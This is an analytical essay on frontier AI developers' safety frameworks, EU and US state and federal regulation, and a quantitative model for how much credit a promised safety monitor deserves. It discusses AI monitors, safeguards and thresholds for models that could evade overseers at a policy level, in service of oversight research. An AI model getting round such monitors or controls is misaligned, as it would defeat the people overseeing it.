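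Google's highest threshold is reached when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. Like Anthropic, Google recommends security at about RAND's SL4 for such a model and stresses that the whole industry would have to adopt it. Google does not list the other safeguards in advance because it cannot always anticipate what future models will need. Staff must develop and test safeguards, write a safety case and get internal approval before release. Google can keep training the model in the meantime if it judges the model's security adequate, for example because it matches the security of similar models elsewhere.

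Google's glossary describes residual risk as what remains "after all planned mitigation strategies have been implemented". This is sound if staff assess the risk once the safeguards are working. If they assess it earlier, they count unfinished safeguards as if they were complete. Google's instructions to test how well the safeguards work suggest that the assessment should come after they are working, but a reviewer should still ask which ones were running on the day of the assessment. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, considers the update an improvement overall but calls its new section on governance thin.

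In April 2026, Meta replaced "Stop" at its Critical threshold with "Develop with Mitigations", which weakened the rule less than the wording suggests. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) required a stop only until Meta had "identified" adequate safeguards, much as OpenAI's halt ends once OpenAI has specified them. Meta now has to define, implement and validate the safeguards before it continues development. It also widened the threshold, which used to cover only models that would "uniquely enable" a route to catastrophe and now covers models whose continued development could "substantially contribute" to one. Under the new rule, though, Meta decides what risk is acceptable, and it promises to protect Critical models from theft only as far as is "commercially practicable".

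Meta also published some performance standards, which few developers do. In one example, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time on a test of requests that could help someone build biological weapons, and at least 40 per cent of the time when testers use typical attacks. A model could give unsafe answers to 60 per cent of requests under these attacks and still meet the standard, which seems far too lenient for biological weapons. Outsiders can object to the standard only because Meta published it.

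Meta provisionally rates a model High for cybersecurity if it does well enough on simple hacking challenges. It does not deploy the model until staff have finished harder, more realistic tests.

xAI went in the other direction. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated December 30, it set two numerical limits for release. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and had to be dishonest less than half the time on a test that pressures it to lie. xAI planned to add limits based on other tests. Six months later it published a version with no numerical limits and no plan to add any. The company now refers to risk tiers without listing them, and promises to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. An outsider could have checked a model against the December limits, but has no way to check it against this promise.

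Microsoft expects to protect Critical models with hardened workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network, but says security practices need to mature first. If it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, it will pause development and deployment until its safeguards are adequate. It has not yet set thresholds for loss of control or harmful manipulation, so nobody can yet say what would trigger a pause for those two risks. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in a year, which shows that the company has a working review process but not how close it is to securing a Critical model.

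### Twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the twelve frameworks that companies had published by 2025 against 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, mostly from the nonprofit SaferAI, published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each company on each criterion.

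Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion:

| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, including safeguards | 21% | 54% |
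| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap between the columns makes it harder to claim that better promises are impossible, because at least one competitor has already made each of them. The gap is widest for governance, where companies can borrow practices from other industries without waiting for research. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

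The researchers found that companies tend to commit to developing safeguards instead of specifying them, and say they "may consider" major steps such as a pause. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Several also measure their risk against what competitors have released. Google still does this in its 2026 framework, reasoning that a new model adds little risk if equally capable models with few safeguards are already available. If every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one could lower the standard for all.

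The scores measure written commitments, and a company may act less or more carefully than it has promised. Scoring also involves judgement, and the benchmark reflects what older industries do. All four frameworks in the first table are newer than the study, and Meta would probably do better now on naming who makes decisions. The Future of Life Institute moved Meta from sixth place to fourth and xAI from fourth to seventh in its July 2026 safety index, though the index covers much more than frameworks.

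### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the most capable general-purpose models. To show that they comply, companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission and published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all of it, and xAI signed only the part on safety and security, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article. Meta declined to sign. Companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's requirements another way.

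Under the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a signatory must write a framework that includes:

- a high-level description of its "implemented and planned" processes and measures
- measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not yet reached
- a high-level description of the safeguards it would need at each tier
- estimates of when it expects to have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far, with the assumptions behind them
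- the people or bodies responsible for managing the risks

A company therefore has to describe its future safeguards before it needs them. Google's position that it may choose safeguards once a model reaches a threshold is in tension with this duty, although its recommended security levels and examples of safeguards may be enough for a high-level description. xAI's public framework has no tiers. But signatories give their full frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and publish only summaries where necessary, so the office may have seen more than the public.

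This part of the Code requires signatories to estimate when the danger will arrive, but not when each safeguard will be ready, which a reviewer needs to know just as much. The six-month gap in Anthropic's plans is visible only because the company published both kinds of date. A signatory that publishes only its estimates of when the danger will arrive still complies, but reviewers cannot see any such gap in its plans.

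The Code is strict about planned safeguards once a company wants to proceed. A signatory may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for safeguards failing or attackers getting around them. If the risks are not acceptable, the company must fix that "prior to proceeding", by adding safeguards or by restricting or withdrawing the model. A company would therefore struggle to justify release by citing a monitor it plans to add six months later. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that these requirements went far beyond industry practice at the time.

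Under the Code, the company itself still decides whether it can release a model, and it also chooses most of the performance standards. It must give the AI Office a report justifying the decision, normally by the day it releases the model, but it does not have to wait for a reply.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these parts of the AI Act on August 2, 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents and evaluate a model. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to add safeguards, and it can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading answers to its requests. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

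The fines apply only to breaches of the Act, so a signatory that misses a safeguard it promised under the Code has not automatically broken the law. But it loses its easiest way to show compliance, and the AI Office has a reason to investigate. The power to withdraw a model could matter more than the fine, if the Commission is willing to use it against a product that many European businesses depend on.

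### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main requirements are that developers publish a framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services and report serious safety incidents, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The assessments cover a company's own use of its models and are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Earlier proposals would also have required outside audits, as Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* explains.

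California's *SB 53* requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to describe in a framework how they apply safeguards and how they check that these are adequate before releasing a model or using it extensively themselves. Developers must follow their frameworks, but the law sets no minimum for the safeguards. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

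Suppose a company writes in its framework that a monitor will be working by March. If it never intended to build the monitor, it has made a false statement and can be fined. If it meant what it wrote but engineers hit an unexpected problem, the exemption probably protects the statement, though the company may still have broken its framework by missing the date. If it wrote only that it "aims" to finish by March, it has probably broken nothing. It can also change the date if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

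This gives companies a reason to promise less. xAI dropped its numerical limits six months after the law took effect, but there is no evidence that the law was the reason. Meta added numbers in the same period. For a company at the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The embarrassment of a public lawsuit may deter it more than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Developers will have to publish frameworks describing their safeguards and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state can seek penalties of up to $1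 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and false statements count as violations.

The two states' laws mainly impose financial penalties for some lies and some broken promises. Neither law requires approval before release, sets a performance standard or deadline for a safeguard, or creates a licence that the state could revoke.

### OpenAI's compliance document

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's official framework for SB 53 and the public summary of its framework for the EU. It divides cyber capabilities into three tiers, and the third closely matches the Critical threshold that Astra later crossed. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy a model until it has implemented, and not just specified, additional safeguards that reduce the risk sufficiently.

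OpenAI also commits to deciding every six months whether the report on each of its most capable models needs updating, and to publishing material changes to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. If it finds that it has not followed the EU Code, it will write and carry out a plan to correct this. The document does not list the safeguards each tier requires or estimate when models will reach the next tier. The AI Office may have received this information in the full version.

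California can fine a company for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53. OpenAI has designated a newer document as that framework, but its promise to halt development of a Critical model appears only in its separate Preparedness Framework. The attorney general might argue that the two documents should be treated together, since OpenAI says they jointly set out its practices. Otherwise, the state would probably have to show that the promise to halt was false or misleading, which is harder than showing that OpenAI broke it.

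The compliance document also applies mainly to models OpenAI has released to the public. It covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around its overseers. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 concerned training, which is an earlier stage.

METR (2025) published a template, based mainly on the EU Code, that companies can use to write such documents. METR warned that it did not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

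### The federal proposals of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals in the US Congress, none of which had become law by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act sets the clearest condition on release, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A developer whose monitor was unfinished would have to persuade the regulator that the model was safe without it, or wait. An overworked regulator would delay a model under this system, but might let it through if the government only had the power to block releases, because it would then have to act in time to stop one.

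Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block a dangerous model but would set no binding federal safety standards. Developers would have no federal performance standard to build towards, and officials would have more room to yield to pressure in a particular case. Approval under the MONITOR Act would raise the same problem unless the regulator published in advance what a safeguard must achieve.

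The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could check whether a promised safeguard was running, which readers cannot tell from a published framework. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Liability rules don't require anyone to define a good safeguard in advance, but they apply only after harm has occurred, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company could pay. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

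Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, around the earliest that Anthropic thinks AI could automate large research teams, the measures would begin around July 2028. Until then, people would be exposed to risk while the government built its own safeguards.

Amodei's outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) resembles these proposals in many ways, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. That power would apply earlier than a check at release. Amodei also suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Like Anthropic's delay to its own training, this sets a minimum wait rather than a performance standard. David Sacks, an adviser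 to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

A power to block a release is also different from a power to revoke permission later. A regulator needs the power to revoke if a monitor passes its test and then deteriorates, as Chevron's carbon storage did.

### Disclosure or approval

The best reason to rely on disclosure is that nobody yet knows which standards to require. A legislature that had copied xAI's limits in December 2025 could have made a 50 per cent dishonesty rate legally acceptable. Developers also replace their tests often, because models soon do well on them. Anthropic argued for transparency rules with flexible, lightweight standards that could change as experts agreed on better practices, combined with a ban on lying about compliance. Published frameworks also let companies copy each other's best ideas, and the gap between the median and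 best-practice scores shows how much a typical framework could improve this way.

However, disclosure helps only if somebody can act on it. A law that required only honesty would let a developer report that its safeguards for a dangerous model were unfinished and release the model anyway. OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical two days before releasing it. A reader who had found a serious flaw in the safeguards would have had no legal way to delay the release.

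Supporters of approval can answer part of the argument that the science is too young. An official may not know how to calculate the chance of a catastrophe, but can check that a monitor runs on every route into a model and measure how many staged attacks it catches. The FDA approves some drugs on uncertain evidence of benefit, but when it makes safety controls a condition of sale, they must be in place first. Approval also lets someone without a financial interest in the release make the decision.

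Such a rule could leave security teams waiting for a model that would help them find flaws, while attackers used one from a country without the rule. Small companies might struggle with the paperwork, which is one reason California limits most of its requirements to developers with large revenues. A regulator with too few experts could end up relying on the companies' own tests.

A regulator that has the power to refuse approval might still grant it on the basis of planned safeguards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could have stopped licensing reactors when the waste repository fell behind schedule, but for decades it instead revised its forecast of when a repository would be available. If Congress wants approval to depend on safeguards that already work, it will have to write that requirement into the law.

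## Calculating how much a promised control lowers risk

A reviewer who gives a promised safeguard some credit has to decide how much, based on how well it will work, when it will start and whether it will arrive at all. A small model can combine these three factors, using illustrative numbers.

### The formula and an example

Suppose a company releases an AI model now and promises to add a monitor later. The expected harm over H months is

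r × ∫₀ᴴ (1 − eF(t)) dt

Here r is the monthly risk without the monitor, such as the chance of a serious attack. Once the monitor works, it removes a fraction e of that risk. F(t) is the probability that it works by month t, which rises over time but may never reach one. In month t, eF(t) is the share of the risk the monitor is expected to remove, and 1 − eF(t) is the share that remains. The integral adds up the remaining shares over the whole period.

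Suppose the risk r is 0.1 per cent a month, the period H is 24 months, and the fraction e of the risk that the monitor removes while it runs is 80 per cent. Without a monitor, the risk over two years is 2.4 per cent. If the monitor is certain to start working on schedule after six months, people face the full risk for six months and a fifth of it for the other 18, which comes to 0.96 per cent. The monitor therefore cuts the two-year risk by 60 per cent, not 80.

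Suppose the monitor has a 50 per cent chance of arriving at month 6, a 30 per cent chance of arriving at month 18 and a 20 per cent chance of never arriving. The risk in these three cases is 0.96, 1.92 and 2.4 per cent. The weighted average is about 1.54 per cent, which is 36 per cent lower than the risk with no monitor. A reviewer who counted the monitor as already running would have put the risk at 0.48 per cent, less than a third of the correct figure.

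A shorter calculation uses the average time the monitor works. On these odds, that is 10.8 months out of 24, or 45 per cent of the period, and 80 per cent of 45 per cent is 36 per cent.

### Waiting or limiting access

If the company delays release until the monitor works, the expected harm falls to about 0.22 per cent, but customers lose an average of 13.2 months of use. The company could instead admit some users early. The table assumes that risk is proportional to the number of users.

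| Policy | Expected harm over 24 months | Full months of use lost, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now and add the monitor later | 1.54% | 0 |
| Admit a quarter of users until the monitor works | 0.55% | 9.9 |
| Admit a tenth of users until the monitor works | 0.35% | 11.9 |
| Wait until the monitor works | 0.22% | 13.2 |

Vetted testers may each be much less dangerous than a typical user, which would make limited access more attractive. But admitting fewer users does little to prevent theft of the model's weights, because a thief doesn't need an account.

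Each month of use that the company gives up avoids r, or 0.1 percentage points, of risk. If the company can stop and restart freely, its decision about this month therefore doesn't depend on F(t). If a month of unguarded use is worth the risk, the company could justify it without promising anything, and if it isn't, a safer month next year doesn't change that.

The calculation also overstates the gate's benefit if attackers can switch to a rival's model. If 40 per cent of the unguarded risk would occur anyway through other models, waiting avoids 0.79 percentage points of risk in the example instead of 1.32. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the release of open-weight AI and counts both the losses from delay and the harm that accumulates before release. Its model also allows selected defenders to receive the system before the public does.

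### When risk changes over time

Risk is unlikely to stay constant while AI improves. If it starts at 0.1 per cent a month and doubles every year, the two-year total without a monitor is 5.2 per cent. With the same odds of delivery, the promised monitor reduces this to 2.9 per cent. This 44 per cent cut is larger than the 36 per cent cut under constant risk, because the monitor is most likely to be running in the later, more dangerous months. But the remaining risk is almost twice as high as under constant risk, so a reviewer who looks only at the percentage removed will be misled.

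Delays may also coincide with fast progress. A jump in a model's abilities can make the model more dangerous and make a monitor obsolete before engineers finish it. Suppose the monthly risk is 0.05 per cent if the monitor arrives at month 6, and 0.15 per cent if it is late or never arrives. The average monthly risk is still 0.1 per cent and the odds of delivery are the same, but the promised monitor now cuts expected harm by only 24 per cent. Separate teams estimating the danger and the schedule could easily miss this connection.

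Published weights are a harder case because nobody can recall them. Any monitor the developer later adds to its own servers has no effect on downloaded copies, so e is zero for those copies, and the exposure continues beyond 24 months.

### The value of waiting to find out

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when its value is uncertain and development cannot be undone. They showed that preserving the land, which leaves the option of developing it later, has an extra value if people may learn more in the meantime, even for someone who does not mind taking risks. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

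The monitor example shows how large this value might be. Suppose a regulator cannot withdraw its approval during the 24 months, although the company can still add the monitor. If one unguarded month brings one unit of expected harm and a month of use brings 0.7 units of benefit, approving the model immediately brings 16.8 units of benefit and 15.4 of expected harm, a net gain of 1.4. A regulator that waits until the monitor works can expect to gain 5.4 units, so waiting is better even though immediate approval also has a positive expected value.

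Of this advantage, 3.2 units come from skipping the first six months, when the monitor cannot be ready. A regulator that had to fix the approval date in advance would gain this much by choosing month 6, the best fixed date. The other 2.2 units come from seeing whether the monitor works before deciding. A regulator that gives the promise full credit loses these 2.2 units because it thinks it has nothing left to learn.

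Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher's result assumes the information will arrive whether or not the project goes ahead. That is a fair assumption about whether engineers can finish a monitor, but a poorer one about how real attackers will respond, because a developer learns that mainly from use, just as Chevron learned about its storage at Gorgon.

When people learn by doing, a small trial can be better than either waiting or full release. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how businesses adopt AI, finds that a pilot is valuable only if it improves what the business can do at the later decision. The paper also cites Adner and Levinthal's warning that a staged plan is not automatically an option. To be one, it must give someone a credible right to choose at the next stage, limit the possible loss, and leave a real decision to make. A staged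 release does not qualify if managers will expand it whatever the results.

Irreversibility can also count against a safeguard. The OECD notes that spending on specialised equipment may be impossible to recover, and a company could likewise waste money on a monitor it turns out not to need. This possibility is a reason to test a cheap version first, but the loss would be small compared with a catastrophe.

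### Estimating the chance of delivery

A company's own schedule is a poor source for F(t), because planners tend to focus on the details of their project and neglect what happened to similar ones. Collins describes a remedy from Lovallo and Kahneman in *The outside view*. Planners choose a class of comparable past projects, find the range of outcomes, and decide where the new project belongs in that range. *From Nobel Prize to project management* examines the method's first use in project management, for a tram line in Edinburgh.

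The result depends heavily on the choice of reference class. Anthropic met most of its Roadmap goals for 2026, but these were mainly short projects that its own staff could finish. The drug trials that ran years past their deadlines may be a better guide to promised evidence, and Gorgon may be a better guide to new equipment that has to work on a large scale. For a monitor that needs a breakthrough in interpretability, the relevant class is research projects, many of which never produce a working tool.

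### Making delivery pay

The chance that the company delivers the monitor also depends on what it gains by doing so. Once the model is on sale, the monitor is only an expense, and it may reduce revenue by blocking paying customers. A company can therefore promise a monitor sincerely and later find that it is better off not delivering it.

A penalty can remove this gain. Let c be the amount the company saves by not delivering, d the probability that somebody detects the failure, and P the penalty. Breaking the promise saves c and costs dP on average, so it stops being profitable when dP is at least c. The smallest sufficient penalty is

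P = c/d

If the monitor would cost $20 million and a company that fails to build it has a one in four chance of being caught, the penalty must be at least $80 million to offset the saving. If a company that does build it still has a 5 per cent chance of being wrongly penalised, building it lowers the chance of a penalty by only 20 percentage points, and the minimum rises to $20 million divided by 0.20, or $100 million. California's maximum of $1 million for one violation would offset a saving of only $250,000 at the same rate of detection, leaving aside bad publicity.

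This minimum penalty makes delivery worthwhile for the company but does not reflect the harm to everyone else. The standard formula for a penalty that does, given by Polinsky and Shavell (2008) in *law, public enforcement of*, is the harm divided by the probability of detection. In the first example, an on-time monitor removes 1.44 percentage points of risk. If a serious attack would cost $100 billion, leaving out the monitor causes $1.44 billion of expected harm, and dividing that by the 25% chance of detection gives a penalty of $5.76 billion. The minimum penalty is enough if the regulator knows what the monitor costs. But the company knows the cost better and has a reason to understate it, so the regulator should add a generous margin.

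Polinsky and Shavell also explain why it can be better to penalise a dangerous act than the harm that may follow. A smaller penalty can deter the act, which matters when a company could not pay for the full damage. A company worth $10 billion will not be deterred enough by any fine that follows an attack causing $100 billion in damage, but it can pay a fine for missing a deadline.

With an assurance bond, the company deposits the money in advance and gets it back when it delivers the promised control. Costanza and Cornwell (1992), in *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty*, argue that such a bond can shift the burden of proof to the polluter. Here, the company would have to prove that the monitor works, so it would no longer save money if a failure went unnoticed. In the formula, d becomes the chance that inspectors detect false proof, which should be higher than the chance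 that they discover an undisclosed failure on their own.

The bond also needs a deadline. At 6 per cent interest, an $80 million deposit costs the company $400,000 a month, so a company that saves more than that by postponing the monitor has reason to keep postponing it.

*Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities* (Perrings, 1989) proposes that companies deposit a bond for activities with no precedent, where nobody can calculate the probabilities. For the familiar parts of an activity, the authority would set the deposit at the expected loss. For the new parts, it would set the deposit at the worst loss it found believable, then adjust the amount as research changed its view. The company would then have a financial reason to investigate dangers before they appeared, and the interest on the deposit would pay for public research.

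The worst plausible loss from advanced AI may exceed any developer's wealth, so requiring a bond of that size would amount to a ban. *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) lists lack of ready money, legal restrictions and moral hazard among the main limits of bonds. An example of moral hazard is that an authority that keeps forfeited deposits might be tempted to declare that a working monitor has failed.

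In practice, governments often set bonds far too low. Companies that drill for oil and gas on US federal land must post bonds towards the cost of cleaning up their wells. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in *Oil and Gas* (2019) that the average bond in 2018 was worth $2,122 per well, and that 84 per cent of the bonds it could link to wells were probably too small. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), a campaign group, puts the average clean-up cost at $71,000. An operator that walked away from an average well would therefore forfeit a bond worth about 3 per cent of the clean-up cost it avoided.

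The minimum bonds dated from the 1950s and 1960s until the government raised them in 2024, to $150,000 for a single lease and $500,000 for all of an operator's leases in a state. In June 2026 it proposed going back to $10,000 and $25,000, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the government. A bond that was large enough when the regulator set it can therefore become too small through inflation or lobbying.

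### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

Critics can object that nobody knows r, e or F(t) accurately, and that a formula makes guesses look like measurements. The Boeing 737 MAX airliner is a strong example. In October 2018 one crashed in Indonesia after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed its nose down. In December the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix there could be more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, a month before Boeing's April 12 target for the fix, as Insurance Journal (2020) reported.

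The FAA's estimate was for a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft, and fewer than 400 were in service by March. If crashes are proportional to the number of aircraft, its figures give about a 2 per cent chance of a crash between December and July. But the FAA had assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly when the software misfired. Boeing had not told the FAA that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had found the result "catastrophic". If one pilot in ten failed to react properly, the same calculation would give a chance of about 20 per cent. The fix was also late. The FAA did not clear the aircraft to return to service until November 2020, after a 20-month review.

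Leaving out the numbers would not have prevented the FAA's errors. Anyone who lets an aircraft fly because a fix is coming assumes that the risk in the meantime is small, even if they don't write that down. Because the FAA recorded its figure of one in 100, others could later see that it was implausible, though they should have had the chance to challenge it before the second crash.

Nuclear regulators use a similar calculation more cautiously. When a plant wants more time to repair safety equipment, NRC guidance is to multiply the added risk by the time the equipment is out of service. The NRC does not accept a request based on this result alone. The plant must also keep other layers of protection, and should not claim high reliability based on "optimistic program assumptions".

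A reviewer who counts a promised control in full is assigning a probability of one that it will work from the first day, which is harder to defend than a rough estimate. Suppose an optimist gives the monitor an 80 per cent chance of arriving at month 6 and a 20 per cent chance of arriving at month 18, while a pessimist gives it a 10 per cent chance of month 6, a 30 per cent chance of month 18 and a 60 per cent chance of never arriving. The optimist should lower their estimate of the two-year risk by 52 per cent and the pessimist by 12 per cent. Neither can justify the 80 per cent reduction that comes from counting the monitor in full. If nobody can finish the monitor before month 6, the reduction can be at most 60 per cent, whatever odds a reviewer chooses.
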